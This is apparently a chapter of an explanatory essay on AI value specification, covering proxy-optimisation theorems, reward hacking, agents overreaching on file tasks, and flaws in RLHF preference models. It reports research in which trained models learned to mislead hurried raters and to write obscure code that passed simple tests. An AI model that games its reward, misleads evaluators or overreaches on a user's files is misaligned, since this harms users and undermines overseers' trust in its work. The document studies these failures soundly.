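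Now suppose the agent spares the passwords and sorts the remaining files into neat subfolders. The owner might have agreed to this beforehand, because it sounds tidy. The next morning they can't find anything, and realise that they liked having the notes next to the files they describe. People recognise a wish like this when they see the result, and usually express it as a complaint. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions and identified failures by finding where the developer pushed back. Failures became less common over time, but a growing share of them were violations of constraints. Pushback is good evidence that something went wrong, but pushback alone can't show whether the developer had the wish all along or discovered it on seeing the result.

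The owner may not have decided what they want done with the notes. Suppose the notes are plans for a project the owner has half given up, and after rereading them and thinking about it over a weekend, the owner still doesn't know whether they will go back to it. Whether the notes are clutter depends on that decision, so there is no hidden answer for an agent to find. Qu and colleagues count the notes as a file to keep, which is sensible for a benchmark, and they acknowledge that their method works only for boundaries that somebody can list in advance. Their results therefore don't cover cases where the owner has no answer.

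Leaving a contract term open for later negotiation is the closest legal parallel, but an inexact one. The parties to a contract usually know what they want and are waiting to learn some fact, such as next year's price of peas, whereas the owner of the notes hasn't yet decided what they want.

### Does common sense close the gaps?

Many people would object that this is mostly out of date, because the StarCraft agents started with no knowledge of people, while a modern language model has read millions of examples of what people mean by "clean up". They are largely right about unstated wishes. The agents got the lowest possible score for overreach in about seven in ten of Lim and Neo's main tests, even though the researchers had designed the scenarios to tempt them.

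Models don't reliably meet requirements that users leave unsaid. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) took 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, left some of them out of the prompts, and checked whether the models met them anyway. They often did, but inconsistently, and performance on unstated requirements was more likely to get worse when the developer updated the model. Putting every requirement into one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models then followed the instructions less well. Newer models are probably better at this, but users who rely on a model's guesses still can't be sure that the next version will make the same ones.

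Knowing what someone wants also doesn't guarantee doing it, as with the NetHack competitors and probably some of the models in AISI's cheating tests. The software around a model also affects how often it overreaches. In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably had the same common sense in Claude Code and OpenHands, but it overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

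Common sense helps less with wishes that people recognise only when they see the result. A model can learn that most people dislike having their files rearranged, but a particular owner may be an exception and may give the wrong answer if asked. Showing the owner a preview would work better than guessing or asking. If the owner hasn't decided what they want, there is no settled wish to guess, and the most a model can do is notice that they are undecided.

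That may be enough for the folder. People who don't know whether they want their old notes usually know that they don't want a program to delete them without asking. So even when people's preferences are unsettled, the worst outcomes often violate a clear wish about who decides, and an agent can avoid them by leaving the notes where they are. This supports the engineering view, since nobody has to resolve anything about the owner's values to build such an agent. Leaving things alone doesn't work for the novelist, though, because a chatbot that has read the manuscript has to reply, and its reply will either mention the weak ending or leave it out.

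## Why can a small omission from the goal ruin the result?

If an agent tidying the folder of five files makes the right decision on four but deletes the one with the passwords, the owner won't regard the result as 80% good.

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes a similar claim about the whole future. It argues that human value has many parts, and that losing just one can leave a future with almost nothing worth having. A mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the wish not to repeat itself, might work out the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether the discovery or the friend was real. Yudkowsky adds that only some omissions would be this bad.

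The essay mostly gives examples, and the arguments are in Yudkowsky's earlier posts. Other researchers have since modeled the problem mathematically, which makes it easier to see what has to be true for a small omission to do so much damage.

### How the resources drain away

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a machine about only a smaller number of them, J. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up limited resources and has a minimum level. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its proxy, which depends only on the J attributes.

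Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the process has settled with an unmentioned attribute still above its floor. The machine could lower that attribute slightly, which would free resources without affecting the proxy, and then use those resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process hadn't settled. A machine whose proxy ignores an attribute will therefore lower it as far as a machine built to minimize it would.

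Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and value the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. But well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement quality as their proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. They also tried every other pair of attributes, and each one eventually left the designers worse off than when they started.

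A second theorem shows that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to a given level or below, however low that level is, if two conditions hold. First, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must have a low enough minimum. Second, repeatedly changing the world in any single direction must eventually lead to a world that is either impossible or worse than the given level. The second condition tends to hold when people care less about each extra unit of something they already have a lot of, or when each extra unit takes more resources to produce than the last.

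The assumption that every attribute uses up resources isn't always true. One objection in the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, a blog post about Yudkowsky's claim, is that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to. Good things can be by-products too. A school judged only on exam results will probably still produce some friendships, because it has to put children in the same room. A good that the goal leaves out is in danger when the machine can gain something by cutting it.

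### Which goods can replace each other

Even when the optimiser does take resources away from the goods that the proxy omits, the damage varies greatly. Suppose you have 10 units to divide between two goods, x and y, and the proxy counts only x. The optimiser puts all 10 units into x. Your loss depends on how you value the two goods in combination.

| Value | Best split | All 10 units in x | Loss |
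|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | none |
| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| x · y | 25 | 0 | 100% |

The goal omits y in every row, and the optimiser is the same. In the first row, the goods are perfect substitutes: a unit of one always makes up for a unit of the other, so omitting y does no harm. In the second, each extra unit of x is worth less than the last, and plenty of x makes up for only part of the missing y. In the last, x is worthless without y.

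The contrast is even sharper with more goods. Suppose ten units are divided equally among ten goods. If the proxy omits one good, the units are divided equally among the other nine. If value is the sum of the square roots, it falls from 10 to 9 × √(10/9), or about 9.49, a loss of 5%. If value is the product, it falls from 1 to 0. So a goal that is 90% complete can produce 95% of the value or none of it, depending on what people want rather than on the engineering.

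The United Nations had to make a choice like this for its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The index used to be a plain average of the three. Ravallion explains in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that this treated them as perfect substitutes, and that to avoid this the UN switched to a geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. Under the old method, a country that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 and a country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 both get 0.6. Under the new method, the first gets about 0.5 and the second gets zero.

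The UN still uses a plain average within education to combine the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) defend this on the ground that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are very eager to get all their children into school. Both choices required somebody to decide how far a gain in one thing makes up for a loss in another, which no amount of data on schools and incomes could have settled.

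Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays about how good the future could be, suggests that on many moral views the value of the future behaves like a product of several factors. Its toy model treats the factors as independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A single low factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

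This arithmetic is convincing only if there is a good case for multiplying. Forethought's best everyday example is someone whose life is going well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and who may be much less well off than a list of their advantages would suggest. That seems right, but such a life is usually still worth a lot, which fits the square roots better than the product. Probably most goods can partly replace one another and a few can't be replaced at all, which would agree with Yudkowsky's remark that only some omissions ruin everything.

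Adding an unwanted goal tends to do less harm than leaving out a wanted one. *On the fragility of values* argues, given an assumption about scale, that a machine pursuing all human values plus something unrelated would still produce a good world. In the square-root example, suppose the proxy also counts a useless third good, z, in the same way as the others. The optimiser then spends a third of the units on z, and value falls from 4.47 to 3.65. It falls further, to 3.16, if the proxy instead omits y.

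### Proxies that leave nothing out

Adding y to the list works if the designer forgot y by accident, as the StarCraft designers forgot about regrowing shields. But even a complete list may not be enough.

Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy can also count every attribute and still be simpler than the true value. For example, a designer who knows that two things matter, but not how much each matters, might just add them together.

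In the two-goods example, suppose true value is x · y and the proxy is 1.01x + y. The proxy counts both goods and weights them almost equally, but moving a unit from y to x always raises it by 0.01. The optimiser therefore moves every unit to x, and true value falls from 25 to 0.

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about proxies like this one, which increase with everything people care about but trade those things off at different rates. Their result uses what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of possible worlds in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the possible worlds are limited in extent, as they are with 10 units, a proxy of this kind can guarantee an outcome as bad as a given level exactly when the frontier contains a point that bad.

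Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It could still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them, because that point is on the frontier. Counting everything still guarantees that the agent ends up on the frontier, so it won't give up satisfaction unless it can serve more meals by doing so. How bad the result can be again depends on how well the goods replace each other. In the two-goods example, the worst point on the frontier is worth 3.16 with square roots and 0 with the product.

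So a designer may know everything people care about and still need to know how much of one thing they would trade for another, which is much harder to state. Most restaurant owners could immediately say that they care about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but fewer could say how many extra meals would make up for a 5% drop in satisfaction, and their answer might be different on a busy night.

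### How accurate does a proxy have to be?

A designer might settle for an incomplete proxy if raising it never lowers the true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when such proxies exist. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

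"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its score in a way that makes the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Ignoring differences in the rooms' importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, treating them as equal does no harm. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot will wrongly prefer cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the kitchen alone.

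The safe cases disappear once the robot may act at random. Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally and the proxy ignores the kitchen. If the robot tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, the policy is worth 0.5 on average to the owner and scores the same on the proxy. If it always cleans the kitchen, the policy is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. The owner prefers the second policy, but the proxy scores the first higher, so the proxy is hackable.

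Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its score never lowers the true reward. They prove that, over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered. Other unhackable proxies exist when the robot chooses from a finite list of policies, except in a rare special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified.

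This is a demanding standard, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues partly agree. Their definition counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that neglects the dishes but solves climate change. In practice, there is no need to worry that a dishwashing robot will find that policy and then give it up to wash dishes.

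We can also learn very little about human values from the theorem, because it holds for any true reward, even that of an agent that wants only a clean room. It shows that nearly every imperfect proxy could go wrong somewhere, but it can't be evidence that human wants are especially complicated.

Cross and colleagues ask only how accurate a proxy must be to rule out catastrophe. They define catastrophe as the case where optimising the proxy ever harder drives human value down to the worst possible level. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people give each one a value from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best). Training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most some fraction β of the states.

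Suppose that people value some states more than others and regard none as perfect. Then a catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1 / (number of states).

A single wrong entry is enough to ruin the result. One example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, with a train approaching each.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
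| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but optimising its values still causes the crash. More switches make the required accuracy much harder to reach. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9% of them and still rank the crash highest.

Their second theorem covers people who do regard some states as perfect, and who use at least three different values overall. The condition becomes

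β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

If people rated the outcome where both trains go straight at 1.0, a mistake about the crash could at most produce a tie for first place. To guarantee the crash, the agent would also have to be wrong about the perfect state, so two of the four entries would have to be wrong instead of one. Cross and colleagues take this to mean that less picky people are safer, which is partly true, but some of the extra safety comes from the scale, which stops at 1, so the agent can't rate the crash above a perfect outcome.

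### Would training find the bad proxy?

These theorems show that ruinous proxies exist, but not how often training produces one, as Cross and colleagues make clear. In their continuous model, where a state can vary smoothly, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test is. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state, along with some other adjustments. They accept that this function isn't particularly natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

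Good proxies may also be rare among all possible proxies but not among the ones engineers build. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a similar point about good futures. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

The comparison works less well when mistakes are hard to notice. An aircraft that can't fly is obviously a failure, but if only one of the 1,024 railway settings were wrong, someone who checked 100 at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding it. An optimiser would choose the wrong setting if it had the highest score. A proxy can therefore look accurate in testing and fail in use, as the reward for finding the Oracle in NetHack did.

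How much harm this selection does depends on how common huge errors are. Each option's proxy score can be treated as its true value plus an error. If errors are distributed like human heights, with almost no extreme values, the options with the highest scores will usually be good. If errors are distributed like personal fortunes, with a few enormous values, the top options will mostly owe their high scores to their errors.

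Mathematicians call the second kind of distribution heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which heavy-tailed errors lead to overoptimisation even though the true value isn't heavy-tailed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of the problem, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which form applies to a given system has to be tested empirically, and researchers have measured overoptimisation directly in preference models.

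The evidence from smaller experiments is mixed. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately wrote flawed proxies for several environments and trained agents on them. The agents hacked the reward in five of nine settings, which is often enough to worry a designer, but they didn't in the other four.

The results also depend on optimising a fixed proxy indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when true value does. If x and y start at 2 units each, with 6 units unspent, a machine that must keep y at 2 can raise x to 8, which increases the sum of the square roots from 2.83 to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the proxy as circumstances change.

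Neth replies that both remedies require designers to track the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. Neth prefers to stop optimising when things start to get worse, though this can be hard to notice if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick one of the better options but not necessarily the best.

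### Do the theorems need a true value function?

All of these models start with a function that gives the true value of every possible world, so they are hard to use to show that human values are vague or incommensurable. Cross and colleagues can call an entry in the agent's table wrong only because the human column has a number to compare it with. If the owner can't decide whether to keep some old project notes, the human column has no number for them, and the agent's entry can't be called wrong.

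Neth tries to rely on much weaker assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem needs a utility function in which the size of differences matters, and Neth thinks its main condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the lower limit on some valued feature is low enough. In Neth's example, true value is the amount of happiness plus the amount of beauty, neither can go below zero, and the proxy counts only happiness. Optimising the proxy leads to a world worth about 4.25, which is a loss for people who start with 3 of each but a small gain for people who start with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any view that limits how bad things can get, and proxies can obviously fail on those views too.

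Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every best possible world to contain more than the minimum of at least one good the proxy leaves out. If this holds, optimising the proxy can't lead to a best world. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, requires that the present world has more than the minimum of some good the proxy leaves out, and that every possible world with the minimum of that good is worse than the present one. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

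In the two-goods example, if people split all 10 units evenly and value is the sum of the square roots, Actual Balance holds, because the split is worth 4.47 and no world without y is worth more than 3.16. It fails if value is the simple sum, since 10 units of x are as good as 5 of each. Where people start also matters. If they have only 1 unit of each good and are wasting the rest, the sum of the square roots is 2, and a machine that maximises x will improve their lives by raising it to 3.16. If value is the product, the same machine reduces it from 1 to 0.

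Minimal Balance requires only a best world, and Actual Balance requires only a possibly incomplete ranking of worlds from better to worse, so neither condition requires exact quantities of value. Someone who can't rank many pairs of worlds could still accept that a particular proxy would lead to disaster.

But the order must still include some comparisons. Suppose the unmentioned good is beauty. Actual Balance then requires people to judge that even the happiest possible world with the minimum of beauty is worse than the world today. Someone who thinks happiness and beauty are incommensurable may be unable to make that comparison. For that person, Neth's argument doesn't show that maximising happiness would make things worse, or that it would be all right.

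The comparison is much easier when the missing good is essential. The folder's owner may not know how to weigh tidiness against sentimental value, but can say immediately that no amount of tidiness would make up for losing the passwords.

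## Do the ratings used to train AI record what people value?

The theorems about proxies start with a number for how much people value each outcome. Chatbot developers have no such numbers, so they use a preference model fitted to people's ratings instead. This works only if the ratings reflect what the raters care about and the model converts them into values correctly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things: what people really want from an answer, such as its being correct; the rating that a person with limited time gives it; and the score from a program that imitates such ratings. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) A rater can misjudge the answer, and the preference model can misjudge the rater. The final score alone can't show which has happened, and a preference model's own mistakes reveal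 nothing about human values. (Pooling raters who want different things causes further trouble, even if every rating is accurate.)

### A grasp seen from one side

Dharna and colleagues show that having a person watch and judge, a natural response to the CoastRunners failure, can also fail. Their example is the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. The raters only had to choose which of two clips came closer to the goal, so a hand hovering in front of the object probably won early comparisons against hands that were nowhere near it.

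OpenAI's researchers wrote that their method was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". The raters wanted a real grasp both before and after the researchers added depth cues, so their error was purely perceptual.

### Long answers, neat lists and confident wording

Written answers can mislead raters too, because some features of a text are easier to notice than its quality. Thorough answers are often long, so raters who want thoroughness tend to pick longer answers. A preference model trained on their choices may then learn to reward length.

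In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether five features affect which answers people and preference models choose. They used a language model to make answers longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, changing one feature at a time and keeping everything else about the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the preference models' choices.

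The preference models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The training data suggests why. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had picked it 54.4% of the time. This slight lean could easily have another cause, such as experts writing answers that are both more accurate and more technical. The models turned the lean into a much stronger preference for jargon than people showed when jargon was the main difference between the answers.

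Lists are different because people did like them. The models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs, close to people's own rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the preference models on extra examples that penalized all five features, including lists. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3% because the retraining treated a preference that people shared as a defect.

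Correcting a bias can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five preference models a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths problems. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but picked it much more often when it was padded to nearly 500 words. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias towards long answers, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. All five also penalised expressions of uncertainty, and starting a correct answer with one reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

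Even a correction that works as intended may replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The preference model was the same each time, so the overconfidence can't have come from a change in what raters wanted.

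Researchers can easily miss this kind of side effect because they usually test a repaired preference model on a fixed set of answers, whereas training produces new answers that exploit any flaws the repair left. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on such repairs and found that none reports enough evidence to show that its repair removed a bias without creating another or doing other harm.

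### Three minutes to check a long story

Raters who know what they want from an answer may still lack the time to check it. Wen and colleagues studied this with two tasks. In one, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about the passages and 10 students with programming experience for the programs, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

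For the passages, the researchers trained the model using two preference models. One predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other was based on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing each program's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows the results before and after training.

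| Task and reward | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model had learned to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models misled people far less often.

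Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the passage experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The preference models were not given the stories. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the preference model couldn't reward it for being right, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

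Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, so access to the story mattered a great deal. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions.

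Wen and colleagues told the replicators that the omission was deliberate, because real raters often can't check long texts either. That is a fair description of many raters, but the original paper didn't mention the missing text, and a developer who noticed it would normally fix it. The replication greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It doesn't undermine the finding that hurried people accept persuasive wrong answers, and it adds a good example of why ratings fail, since a rating can reward correctness only if the rater has some way to tell what is correct.

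### Vegetables, rehearsals and ladders

Giving raters more time won't help if the problem is how the preference model interprets their choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. She could make the same choice because she enjoys vegetables more, or because she eats them for her health despite disliking them. The assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case, but look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

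Marklund and colleagues use a model with three states to show that confusing means with ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour, even though people usually approve of the means too. Suppose a musician spends most days waiting for a booking. Each day of waiting is worth 0 and has a 1% chance of bringing a booking. A booking leads to a day of rehearsal, which the musician dislikes (−1), then a concert (+20), and then more waiting. The musician can also put off the concert and keep rehearsing indefinitely.

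An average cycle has 100 days of waiting, one of rehearsal and one of performing. It earns 19 points in 102 days, or about 0.19 per day. Rehearsing forever earns −1 per day, and no other plan is worse.

Suppose a proxy gives the correct rewards for waiting and concerts but gives rehearsal +1, a twentieth of the reward for a concert. The normal cycle earns 21 points in 102 days, or about 0.21 per day, while rehearsing forever earns 1 per day. A system that maximises the proxy will therefore never let the musician perform. Any rehearsal reward above about 0.2 points has the same effect, because concerts are rare and rehearsals are always available.

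Ordinary preference learning can easily produce a proxy like this. Christiano and colleagues' method assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. But someone comparing a clip that ends in rehearsal with one that ends in waiting will also think about what comes next, and a rehearsal means that a concert is near. The learned reward for rehearsal then includes some of the concert's value.

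Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, a preference model with unlimited data will learn each state's long-run prospects as the reward. In the musician's case, it would score rehearsal about 18.6 points above waiting and a concert about 19.8 above. More ratings would only make these wrong numbers more precise. Longer clips help somewhat because they include more of the actual rewards, but the learned reward still mixes means with ends.

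Something similar happened in a video game. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands over and over. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then gradually increase the time. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might never increase it, especially since a cured patient would leave.

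The proofs of severe harm apply only to the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems. But the basic problem is hard to dismiss, because it is sensible for raters to prefer the clip that ends in rehearsal.

### Guessing the reason behind a choice

Alice's assistant might do better if it inferred the right reason for her choice, and language models are trained on a great deal of writing about why people choose things. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what kind of reason models tend to infer. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would recommend other doctors who explain things well rather than more family doctors.

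In the benchmark, a fictional user repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. The chosen tool always combines the same value with the same superficial feature. For example, it might always put avoiding harm first and use formal language, while the rejected tool puts justice first and uses informal language. After seeing 5, 20 or 40 such choices, a model predicts the next one, in which the language styles are swapped, so the tool that puts avoiding harm first is now informal. The score is the share of predictions that pick the tool with the value the user chose before.

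The nine models averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. In a comparison of different prompts, scores with the ordinary prompt ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Extra examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average only to 0.33, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

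A low score isn't clearly a mistake, because the earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. Some people choose software for its tone, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, since those models had been told which kind of reason to look for. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options stood for, so much of the difficulty seems to be recognising the value from examples.

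The researchers also checked the materials with people, who picked the matching option 91% of the time. But the participants already knew which value the user preferred, so the check doesn't measure how well people would infer that preference from the choices.

The difficulty comes from the choices on offer, not from vagueness in the fictional user's values, which the researchers decided. If the patient had once chosen between a surgeon who explained everything and a family doctor who explained nothing, the assistant would have learned more from that one choice than from 40 of the earlier ones.

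### When training pushes the score too far

A preference model with some of these faults can still be useful if training relies on it lightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when training relies on it heavily. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have been very expensive, so the researchers used one preference model, the "gold standard", in place of human raters. They trained other preference models on its ratings, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked the gold standard's score throughout.

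The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, and d measures how far the language model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. (It is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence.) The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen here only to show the shape, the formula gives:

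| Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at a distance of about 2.7 and falls to zero by 7.4. Whatever the constants are, the formula predicts that training will reduce the gain to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Such a penalty may keep training from continuing past the point where the gold score peaks, but it didn't raise the peak.

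In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate preference model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and the formula still fitted well. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data affects the result. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

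√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain. With few comparisons, allowing more optimisation soon stops helping and may do harm. Collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Going from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons from a large preference model, and their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Developers can also slow overoptimisation by repeatedly collecting fresh ratings and retraining the preference model, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

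No human took part in the experiments by Gao and Aouad and their colleagues. The gold standard gives every answer an exact, unchanging score, yet overoptimisation still occurs. The falling curve therefore can't be evidence that human values are vague or conflicting. The experiments also leave out raters' mistakes and their preference for answers that agree with them, since the gold standard's scores are correct by definition.

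### Which choices would people stand by?

Raters would clearly take back their verdicts on the robot hand after a better look. The same is true of verdicts on the passages in Wen and colleagues' study, because groups of three to five people with no time limit worked out the correct answers. The extra errors therefore show how little anyone can check in three minutes. The models' strong preference for jargon doesn't reflect a limit of human attention, since people mostly didn't share it.

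Alice, by contrast, would probably choose the vegetables again after a week's thought. Her choice shows that people want many things only for the sake of something else, which a preference model that gives each outcome a single score can hide. It is not evidence that values are vague or contradictory, and Marklund and colleagues' proofs assume that the person has an exact reward for every state. Alice can probably say whether she would still eat vegetables if ice cream were just as healthy. If she has eaten vegetables for so long that she no longer knows, her preference may be unsettled, but none of these experiments tests for that.

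Lists and confident wording are harder to classify. Someone who picks a list over a paragraph with the same content may find lists easier to use, and would pick it again after rereading both. Calling this a bias requires a view about what the answer is for. Fein and colleagues had to take such a view to measure the penalty for doubt, and they ranked a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hesitant correct one, a hesitant wrong one and a direct wrong one. That ranking makes sense for school maths but is less obviously right for medical advice. A frightened patient might reasonably want a doctor to sound sure about a treatment that will probably work, and then want the exact odds the next morning.

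## Why do people prefer an AI that flatters them?

People who had three minutes to judge a long passage often approved wrong answers because they couldn't check them. Flattery is a different problem. Someone who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for praising their business plan knows they enjoyed the praise, but it is much less clear whether the rating also reflects what they want from a chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update

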